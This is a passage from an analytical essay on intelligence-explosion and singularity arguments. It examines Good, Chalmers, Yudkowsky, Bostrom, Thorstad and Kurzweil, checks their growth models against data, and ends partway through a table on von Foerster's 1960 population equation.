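| 100% | 200 | 1,100 | none |
| 101% | 205 | 1,805 | none |
| 110% | 259 | about 1.4 million | none |

Good's first three steps are true in every row.

Shrinking gains don't guarantee a ceiling either. If the gains are 10, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10 and so on, they shrink towards zero, yet the score eventually passes any number. The growth is slow, and a score starting at 100 takes 12,367 generations to reach 200.

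Good suggested that more money or better design could make a machine much more intelligent. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when people are so easy to make. Good replied that it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost of such a machine would make it ultraintelligent. He also guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many. He gave no evidence for either figure, and both concern the first machine rather than its successors.

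### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument with its assumptions in the open. He used three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the cleverest person, and AI++ is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
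3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters" and has a loose timescale. Prinz (2012) summarizes the timescales as centuries for AI and decades for each increase after that, and concludes that AI++ won't come in the lifetime of anyone now alive. The figures don't support that conclusion, because "within centuries" is an outer limit and would also be true if AI arrived next year.

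Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it deliberately. He defends the second by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as writing a program that they can then improve with more computing power or a better algorithm. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but people can't extend that method. If it were the only one, reaching the human level would give no reason to expect anything beyond it.

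The "absent defeaters" clause could make the argument empty. If anything that stops AI++ from arriving counts as a defeater, the conclusion is only that AI++ will arrive unless something stops it. Chalmers avoids this by counting only things that stop intelligent systems from using abilities they have, such as disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. A lack of ability isn't a defeater, so if machines at some level can't design much better ones, the third premise is false.

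Some listeners objected to the paper's terms before it appeared in print. In an account of a talk, posted on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice.

Chalmers deals with the gap in Good's argument in his third premise. He calls the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator δ, and claims that every system in the sequence will create another that is more intelligent by at least δ. Enough steps of that size will reach any level, including AI++. The halving series fails this condition at its second step, where the gain drops from 10 to 5. Chalmers himself describes a similar case, in which a 10% increase leads to one of 5% and then one of 2.5%.

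He rules it out with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence increases, skill at designing intelligent systems increases in proportion. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the scores follow the last row of the table.

Even then, the thesis doesn't imply any particular speed. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations, but the total time depends on how long each generation takes. If each takes a year, the total is 73 years. If the first takes a year and each later one is quicker in proportion to its designer's intelligence, infinitely many generations fit into eleven years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, because better machines are harder to design, the thousandfold improvement takes more than 10,000 years.

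### One data point for proportionality

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis briefly. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that produce a further increase of well over 10%. As evidence, he says that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

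Thorstad has two objections. First, this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements. The thesis has to hold over many generations, so critics can accept that it held in the 1940s and still reject the thesis. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do his work. If so, more intelligence doesn't reliably bring more design ability, even among people.

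The example still fails if "intelligence" is replaced with "design ability" throughout. Turing's computers couldn't design anything, so they had less design ability than he did by any measure. And Turing could design a computer when an average person couldn't, which is a reason to think the difference in their design ability was large.

Both objections succeed against the example, but they don't show that the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers had named the thesis as the most promising place to attack his argument. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) answered 26 commentaries on the paper, and in it he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

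### Yudkowsky's question about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky turned Good's argument into a question about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system or its owners can use its thinking to develop faster hardware or better algorithms for it, which then allow it to do more or better thinking. Yudkowsky asked how large this gain is and how it changes as the system improves. He proposed that each side in the dispute write down the return curves it believes in and say which curves it thinks historical evidence already rules out.

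How steeply the returns on improving intelligence fall is a better question than whether a machine can improve itself, because almost everyone can agree that it could, a little. There is also evidence that bears on the question, and Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Over several million years, our ancestors' brains grew to roughly four times their earlier size, though brains use a lot of energy. If bigger brains had quickly stopped being worth the extra energy, natural selection would have stopped enlarging them. He concludes that returns on improving brains did not fall steeply over that range.

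That is reasonable evidence about brains between an ape's and ours, but it doesn't extend to Good's machine. Selection favors survival and reproduction, which are poor measures of how well an animal could design a mind. Evolution also didn't get better at designing brains as brains improved, so its history contains no example of the loop Yudkowsky is asking about.

Robin Hanson looked for cases where such a loop had run. Early in his debate with Yudkowsky, which they later collected as a book, he imagined a company called UberTool whose tools all help to improve one another, and asked whether investors should believe it was about to take over much of the economy. He compared it to Douglas Engelbart's research group, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart planned for the group to use its own tools to build better ones. The tools were influential, but the group never got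 far ahead of the rest of the computer industry.

This is a real example of something like the halving series. The members of Engelbart's group improved the tools they worked with, but the gains weren't large enough to keep the process growing. One could reply that the tools left the group's brains unchanged, whereas Good's machine would improve the designer itself. That is a fair reason to expect higher returns, but we can't tell from it how much higher they would be.

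### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the question of returns into an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. If an AI system does the designing, and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence I, everything depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

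| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = k | a straight line |
| stays constant | dI/dt = k·I | exponential |
| falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = k·I² | hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |

Bostrom used the last row for his intelligence explosion and supported it with an argument from Moore's law. If a constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, a computer with twice the capacity would gain twice as many units of capacity in a month for the same effort. Each unit would therefore require half as much effort, so recalcitrance would fall as 1/I.

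Thorstad replies that Bostrom gets the history wrong in two ways. Chip-makers didn't keep their effort constant, since they needed about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to sustain Moore's law. Growth in capacity also isn't the same as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

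The point about effort is a weaker objection than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit of improvement, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew by a factor of about three million from 1971 to 2014. If effort rose eighteenfold, the effort per additional transistor still fell by a factor of more than 150,000. That fall is nearly as steep as the one Bostrom assumed, and his equation still gives hyperbolic growth when it is used instead.

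So Thorstad's case against this step rests on his point about capacity. If each doubling of transistors added only a fixed amount of intelligence, then the same gain took eighteen times as much effort at the end of the period as at the start, and recalcitrance rose, as he says. But whether it rose or fell depends on how intelligence is measured, and neither he nor Bostrom has an agreed scale.

Bostrom also gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts that three of them describe real improvements: refining the first emulation of a human brain, training on more text, and running on more hardware. But he denies that these are large enough to cause an intelligence explosion. For example, he notes that people already have the Library of Congress and have gained only limited abilities from it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because no one person has read the whole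 library. A machine that had read it might find connections between books that no single reader has made, though Bostrom hasn't shown how much these would increase its intelligence.

Bostrom's other two reasons are that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might suddenly speed up once it could apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad says these only restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. That seems right, because both are possible but Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

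### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. The first is that extraordinary claims, meaning claims that are improbable before one looks at the evidence for them, need extraordinary evidence. This reason is weak by itself, because someone who expects high returns on reinvestment won't accept that the starting probability is low. Thorstad needs the other four reasons to show why it should be.

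The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are deeper and shrewder. He answers the objection that machines may be better at fishing by saying that the difficulty comes from the pond, so changing the fisherman doesn't remove it. This is true, but it leaves out how much research the machines do. Suppose each generation of machines does 1.5 times as much research per year as the one before. The next improvement then arrives sooner than the last one did if it is 1.2 times as hard to find, but later if it is twice as hard. Thorstad acknowledges that several economic models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity, so this reason alone can't exclude an explosion.

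His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be sped up and the other tenth can't, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths a hundredfold makes the whole 9.2 times faster, and a millionfold makes it just under 10 times faster. Outside the computer, someone still has to mine materials, build factories and generate power. Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His example shows only that the slow tenth limits the gain from speeding up the rest. A designer could replace the algorithm with one that doesn't have the slow part, though replacing factories would be harder.

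Fourth, growth runs into physical limits. Chips already use a lot of energy and produce a lot of heat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and some transistors are only about ten atoms wide. Defenders of the explosion agree that physics will stop it eventually, but dispute how soon. The limits on shrinking transistors also don't show how much software could improve.

For the fifth and most empirical reason, Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in it would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

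The choice of scale matters here too, because the chess and Go results are in Elo points, which are logarithmic. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to supply one that grows exponentially. That is fair, but converting the chess results from Elo into odds provides such a measure, so the shape of the curve does little to settle the dispute. The survey also concerns people giving more computing power to programs that didn't redesign themselves, so it is evidence about the value of hardware and only indirectly about Good's loop.

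Thorstad also considers the objection that AI systems sometimes gain abilities in sudden jumps instead of improving smoothly. He accepts that they do and that a jump or two could in theory lead to superintelligence. But he wants an argument that this is likely, and a few past jumps in particular skills don't provide one.

In the 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", though he also says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial. His five reasons support the weaker claim, that the assumptions are undersupported. They show that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't established that returns will stay high, and they give some grounds for expecting returns to fall, but they don't show that returns will fall fast enough to prevent an explosion.

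### What premises can settle without data

Good described his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer", which he thought was unavoidable in 1965. Even without data, an argument like his can establish that if people can build a machine that is better at designing machines than all of them together, the limits of human intelligence don't set the limit for machines. Anyone who accepts that people can build such a machine but expects progress to stop near the human level has to explain what else would stop it there.

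Whether there is an explosion depends on the ratio between one gain and the next, which the argument can't establish. General reasons for pessimism can't establish it either. The claim that ideas get harder to find is compatible with every row of the table, because each row shows the net effect of the growing difficulty and the designers' growing ability.

Measuring the ratio would be hard even with the loop already running. After ten generations, the series with a ratio of 99% reaches 196 and the one with a ratio of 101% reaches 205. They are within 5% of each other, but the first will level off at 1,100 and the second will grow without limit. To tell them apart, an observer would need a scale on which a gain of ten points means the same at 200 as at 100, and would have to assume that the ratio stays constant in later generations.

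## Charts of past progress: Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Good's argument does not specify how fast machines will improve. Kurzweil extrapolates from how fast technology has already improved, using two kinds of chart. One plots how much computing $1,000 buys, and it is the starting point for his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The other plots the time between milestones in the history of life and technology, and he uses it to argue that everything since the first cells belongs to one accelerating process. The computing chart is much stronger evidence, but his dates also depend on several steps of reasoning that no chart supports.

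### One exponential from many technologies

Kurzweil first stated the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999): "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up." He meant that the interval between important events gets shorter as a process becomes more ordered.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) proposes a mechanism for accelerating progress. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the results of each stage to build the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, which increases the growth rate itself. He treats biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation.

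Kurzweil acknowledges that each technology, which he calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits. Its progress follows a logistic curve, and then another paradigm takes over and continues the exponential growth. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law describes.

Computing has changed its underlying technology four times, which is decent evidence that it tends to find a successor but doesn't guarantee a fifth change. Airliners went from propellers to jets, then stopped getting faster in the 1960s, apart from Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003. Kurzweil could answer that aircraft are not an information technology. In 2001 he applied the law to all of technology, but in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he gave separate rates, with the power of information technologies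 doubling about every year and the rate of "paradigm shift", or innovation in general, doubling every decade. He sets no limit on how long a pause between paradigms may last, so he can always interpret a slowdown as one paradigm levelling off before the next begins.

Kurzweil derives his best-known claim, that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, from a doubling of the rate every decade. Nobody can measure years of progress, so the figure is only an extrapolation of the doubling rule. The same rule gives odd results when applied to the past. Kurzweil says that the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate doubled every decade throughout, the rate in 1900 was about a thousandth of the rate in 2000, and the decade from 1900 to 1910, which included the Wright brothers' first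 flight and Einstein's publication of special relativity, amounted to about five days of progress at the rate of 2000.

### Computing per dollar

The other rate has a unit. In 2001 Kurzweil plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers, in calculations per second for each $1,000 of their price after inflation. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would give a straight line. His points curve upwards. The speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He fitted this formula to the machines of the twentieth century:

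calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

The first three rows describe machines that people had built, and the last two are extrapolations. Kurzweil adds that his figures from 2000 onwards assume a simple type of calculation suited to neural networks, which he estimates is at least a hundred times cheaper than the ordinary kind. He equates that difference with about six years of progress.

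The curve is a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate also grows exponentially, but its value stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's singularity is the part of the curve so steep that it looks vertical to people without enhanced brains.

He also offers a model to explain the curve. Computing power is proportional to V, the knowledge of how to build computers is W, and money spent on computing is N:

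V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × N × V

If spending stays constant, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives an ordinary exponential. If spending grows exponentially, the solution is a double exponential. Kurzweil's published solution mistakenly raises a constant to a multiple of t², which grows faster than an exponential but more slowly than a double exponential. The mistake doesn't affect his dates, because the formula he fitted to the data has the right form. A bigger weakness is the model's first line, which assumes that each addition to knowledge increases computing power by the same amount, however much is already known. The model can't be evidence for exponential growth, because that growth follows from this assumption.

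Others have checked the data. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. This fits Kurzweil's claim that growth has been enormous and faster in the later period. It fits less well with one smooth law operating since the census machines of 1890, because a sudden change of pace when electronic computers arrived would also produce an upward bend in the chart.

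More recent data fit Kurzweil's law less well. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch studied 470 graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI systems run on, released between 2006 and 2021. The number of calculations per second that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. That is roughly a 70-fold gain over fifteen years, compared with about 27,000-fold under Kurzweil's formula. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use would multiply the measured gain by perhaps another ten, which is still far below the formula's figure. The price of computing therefore kept falling exponentially after 2005, but the doubling time seems to have grown longer, when under Kurzweil's law it should have become shorter.

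### From the price of computing to 2029

To turn a price curve into a date for human-level AI, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

For the 2005 book he used a different method. Researchers had built working models of a few brain regions, and he scaled up the computing those models needed to the whole brain. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil says that four such approaches gave between 10^14 and 10^16, and that he took the top of the range to be cautious. He estimated that copying all the details of every neuron in a particular person's brain would take about 10^19.

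If computing per dollar doubles every year, a brain that needs a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought delays his hardware date by only ten years. With a doubling every two and a half years, the same error delays the date by 25 years.

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer to do so by about 2020. He expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In the Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that Kurzweil has bet money that a computer will pass by 2029.

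On Kurzweil's timetable the hardware is ready years before 2029, so the date depends on the software, for which he has no curve like the one for prices. He argues that people will reverse engineer the brain. According to AI Impacts, his reasoning is that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases double about every year, and researchers quickly turn such data into working models, so understanding grows exponentially too. Scanner resolution and database size can be measured, but the conclusion about understanding is a guess about how it depends on data. The neuroscientist David Linden rejects that conclusion because he thinks data about the brain may be growing exponentially while insight grows only linearly. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never measures the progress of software in years, so his argument can't show that the software will arrive in time.

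Kurzweil has also given a much more demanding version of the 2029 milestone. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will then be able to "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could pass a typed conversation test and still be unable to repair a boiler, so anyone checking the forecast in 2029 will first have to choose a version.

### Where 2045 comes from

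Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity sounds exact. The non-biological intelligence that people create in 2045, he says, will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. His calculation has four steps:

1. One brain does 10^16 calculations per second, and ten billion brains, a round figure for humanity, do 10^26.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all those brains together.
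3. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, up from more than $100 billion when he wrote.
4. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's purchases will equal a billion humanities.

The "billion" is therefore just annual spending divided by $1,000. If he had priced a humanity's worth of computing at $1 million instead, his rule would have given an earlier year and a threshold of a million.

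By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power produced in one year will equal that of all human brains in the early 2030s. He says this won't be the singularity because intelligence won't yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts can't see why a billionfold excess would cause a profound disruption if equality doesn't, and the reason can't be found in the price curve or the estimate of the brain's computing power. It also points out that he counts the hardware produced in a year, although he wants to compare the total in use. The difference is probably small if machines last only a few years.

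Kurzweil's threshold comes close to an operational definition, since it has a unit, a value of 10^35 calculations per second, and a date, but it defines only an amount of hardware. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil says the event will be marked by technical progress becoming too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In the next answer he dates it by the billionfold figure. He gives no reason why people should lose track of progress at that amount of computing rather than at a thousandth of it or a thousand times more.

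The predicted year also depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from one brain per $1,000 around 2020 to ten billion brains per $1,000 in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. From the same start, doubling every year gives 2053, doubling every two years gives 2086, and the pace that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured gives about 2102. Even Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives only 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045, about a fortieth of what is needed, and he wrote at the time that $1,000 of computing would match the human race around 2049. Halving his estimate of the brain's computing capacity, as he did between the essay and the book, makes that date only about eight months earlier.

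| Part of the argument | Kurzweil's figure | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing in the past | doubling times falling from three years to one | measurement |
| Price of computing in the 2040s | 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 | extrapolation |
| Computing done by one brain | 10^16 calculations per second | estimate from models of a few regions |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion by 2030 | assumption |
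| Software as capable as a brain | mid-2020s | growth in scanning, with no measure of understanding |
| Threshold for the singularity | a billion times all human intelligence | his choice |

*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, keeps the law and both dates. He extended the price chart to 2023 and gave much more space to large neural networks trained on data, which had produced the progress he once expected mainly from scanning brains. When the book came out, he told *The Guardian* that people would expand their intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. His figure in the earlier book was a billion, but it compared a year's new computing with all human brains, so the two figures measure different quantities.

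### A straight line to the present

The milestone chart in the 2005 book is titled "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The milestones run from the origin of life through the first mammals, *Homo erectus*, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. They fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration.

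On such a chart, a line that falls tenfold for every tenfold drop in age means that each gap is a fixed share of the milestone's age. Kurzweil's caption gives two examples, and in both the gap is about half the earlier milestone's age. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and cells with a nucleus appeared about two billion years later. The personal computer was about 28 years old when Kurzweil published, and the World Wide Web had followed it by 14 years.

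People can produce this pattern by which milestones they remember, even without any acceleration. Suppose they remember one milestone from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after the first is 900 million years, or 0.9 of its age. The gap after the second is 90 million years, also 0.9 of its age, and the ratio is the same for every later gap. The points lie on a straight line, whatever year they draw the chart. The table gives the recent end of two such charts.

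| Age of the milestone | Years to the next one | Date on a chart drawn in 2000 | Date on a chart drawn in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 9,000 | about 8000 BC | about 8200 BC |
| 1,000 years | 900 | 1000 | 800 |
| 100 years | 90 | 1900 | 1700 |
| 10 years | none yet | 1990 | 1790 |

The later chart has nothing between 1000 and 1900, so it omits the events from 1700 and 1790 that once seemed important. If one notable event happened every ten years for a billion years, with no acceleration, historians who kept only the events nearest to the ages on the chart would draw the same line.

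Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, extended Kurzweil's line in September 2005 and found that the singularity should already have been imminent. Kevin Kelly built on this in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He imagined Benjamin Franklin (who died in 1790) drawing the chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen then. A chart drawn when people first built cities or invented radio would have led to the same conclusion. As in his point about the missing knee, Kelly argued that this happens because the chart always ends at "now".

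Kelly exaggerates when he says that any chart with two logarithmic axes has a singularity at the present. If a complete record of the world had one event every ten years, its chart would be a horizontal line, since every gap would be ten years. Because the axes don't create the slope, it comes either from the history or from how people choose events, and the chart can't show which.

Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He replied that one can extend a straight line into the future only if the time axis is linear, and that the milestone charts were meant to show only that there has been acceleration. He is right about the axis, because the present lies infinitely far along a logarithmic scale of years ago, which leaves no room for the future. The most famous picture of a countdown to the singularity therefore can't be used to predict its date. For extrapolation, Kurzweil pointed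 to another chart in the book, which plots how long successive inventions took to reach mass use against the ordinary calendar.

The line would also look different if history were converging on 2045. Suppose each milestone comes when half the time between the previous milestone and 2045 has passed. A milestone in 1965, with 80 years to go, would lead to the next one in 2005. On a chart drawn in 2005, the 1965 milestone would have an age of 40 years and a gap of 40 years to the next milestone, a share of 1, while the share for ancient milestones would stay near a half. The recent end of the line would therefore bend upwards. Kurzweil's two examples have the same share at both ends, as one would expect if the point of convergence is the date of the chart.

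### Whose milestones?

The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events. The chart includes mammals, primates and the human family, and Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions. A chart of cow ancestry made the same way would match Kurzweil's for most of its length.

The objection is more serious than the joke about cattle suggests, because biological categories nest inside each other. Mammals include primates, primates include apes, and apes include the genus *Homo*. A smaller group usually began later than the larger one containing it, so the branches along any single lineage leading to a living species get closer together towards the present. After the last branch in the human lineage, Kurzweil switches to inventions, which came faster than new species for reasons nobody disputes. He plots the arrival of a family of apes and the arrival of the telephone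 on the same vertical axis, as the same kind of step.

In his 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, described notable events over more than 40,000 years as coming at exponentially shorter intervals. He raised the problem of memory as an objection to the pattern he had found.

He counted back from about 2040 in 80-year lifetimes, doubling the distance each time, and found the first civilizations at 64 lifetimes and the bow and arrow at 256.

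He allowed each date an error of about 10%, which makes matches easy to find. On a logarithmic timeline, windows of 10% on either side of his dates cover about 29% of it. If historians can choose from ten events scattered at random between one date and the next, the chance that none of them falls in a window is about 3%.

Schmidhuber asked whether the speed-up might be a by-product of how people allocate memory. His follow-up, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), suggests that people and history books may devote equal space to exponentially longer stretches of the past. A textbook might spend one chapter on the last decade, one on the century before it and one on the preceding thousand years. This rule would produce the spacing in the table above, but he didn't test it.

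### What fifteen lists can and can't answer

Kurzweil expected critics to say he had chosen his events arbitrarily. In the 2005 book he plotted together fifteen lists of key events from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The lists differ on dates and on which events matter, so the points form a thick band, but the band follows the same line.

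Combining fifteen lists is a good answer to anyone who suspects Kurzweil of picking events to suit his theory. It is a weaker answer to Myers, because it cancels only the errors that differ between authors, and human authors can share an interest in their own ancestors. The lists aren't fully independent either, since two of them come from Theodore Modis.

Using fifteen lists doesn't answer Kelly or Schmidhuber. The lists were all written in roughly the same period, so they end at roughly the same date, and if people generally remember the past in the way Schmidhuber suggests, all fifteen will show the effect. Older lists would be a better test. The line from a chronology written in 1800 should run straight to 1800 if the acceleration is a product of memory, but stop short of that date or bend there if the acceleration really happened.

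Modis had merged the events from thirteen of the lists into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. They include the Milky Way, an asteroid collision, the first orangutan and the invention of zero. Kurzweil presents this merging as a way of removing noise, and says the charts show exponential growth in order and complexity, but nobody measured either one. Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. On those assumptions, the complexity a milestone adds is inversely proportional to that time.

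Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his milestones. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them, and argued that the growth of complexity was near its peak rate and would soon slow. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he compared the two forecasts with the twenty years since his original study. The exponential trend implied five new milestones by then, and he found none. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033.

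This is one of the few times anyone has tested the milestone trend against later events. The result is only weak evidence against the exponential, because Modis made the forecast and was also the only judge of whether any new milestones had occurred, whereas the original 28 came from many authors. Someone else could nominate the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing or large language models, and Modis has no rule for deciding whether they qualify.

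### Counting inventions

The physicist Jonathan Huebner, who worked at a US Navy weapons centre, counted inventions instead of choosing a few great ones. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took more than 7,000 innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen since. US patents per American peaked around 1915.

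Kurzweil objected in *New Scientist* that Huebner had used an arbitrary list of events with no basis as a measure of innovation. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the milestone chart. A reference book reflects its editors' judgement, and a patent count also depends on patent law and how companies use it.

Huebner also divides by population, so his rate reflects how productive the average person is as an inventor. The world had nearly five times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so innovations per person could fall by almost 80% while the number per year stayed the same. The speed at which technology changes depends on the total, which may well have risen. But even a slow rise would be a problem for a law under which innovation doubles every decade.

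### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the step from progress in hardware to progress in software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works, and that such understanding doesn't follow the law of accelerating returns. As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

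Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain's design is far simpler than the brain itself. He had already made the argument to Kelly in 2006, when he wrote that the human genome contains only about 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. He reasoned that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome, which has to hold it. The trillions of connections in an adult brain come from repeating a limited number of patterns and from learning, and a scientist who understands a pattern doesn't have to study every copy.

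This shows that Allen and Greaves can't measure the difficulty by counting neurons or connections. But no one can tell from a design's length how long the design will take to understand. The genetic sequence for a protein is short, yet biologists spent about fifty years learning to predict the shapes proteins fold into. In 2010, Myers made the related objection that a genome builds a brain only through the chemistry of cells and a long process of development, which the compressed file leaves out.

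Since then, engineers have built the most capable AI systems by training large neural networks, without first working out how the brain produces thought. So the complexity brake can slow neuroscience without slowing AI, which makes Allen's argument against an early date much weaker. But this doesn't support Kurzweil's reasoning for 2029, which relied on detailed models of the brain arriving by the mid-2020s. He had allowed in 2006 that intelligent algorithms might come from sources other than reverse engineering the brain, but the growth rates he offered for software were those of brain scanners and brain databases.

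## Growth equations that reach infinity, and tests of them in population and economic data

Kurzweil's curves are finite at every date, but an equation published in 1960 reaches infinity. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted it to two thousand years of world population. They found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, and used that date in the title of their paper in *Science*. Governments count population, and the paper gave a formula and a specific day, so anyone could check the claim, and the day has now passed.

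### The population equation of 1960

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster's group argued that this holds for creatures that can't communicate and so have to compete with each other. People can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is like one player in a game against nature. More people might then make life safer and more productive, and the population would grow faster the larger it got. This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section with e close to 1. Fitted to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, it gave

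N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. The typical gap between the curve and the 24 estimates was about 7%.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
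|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

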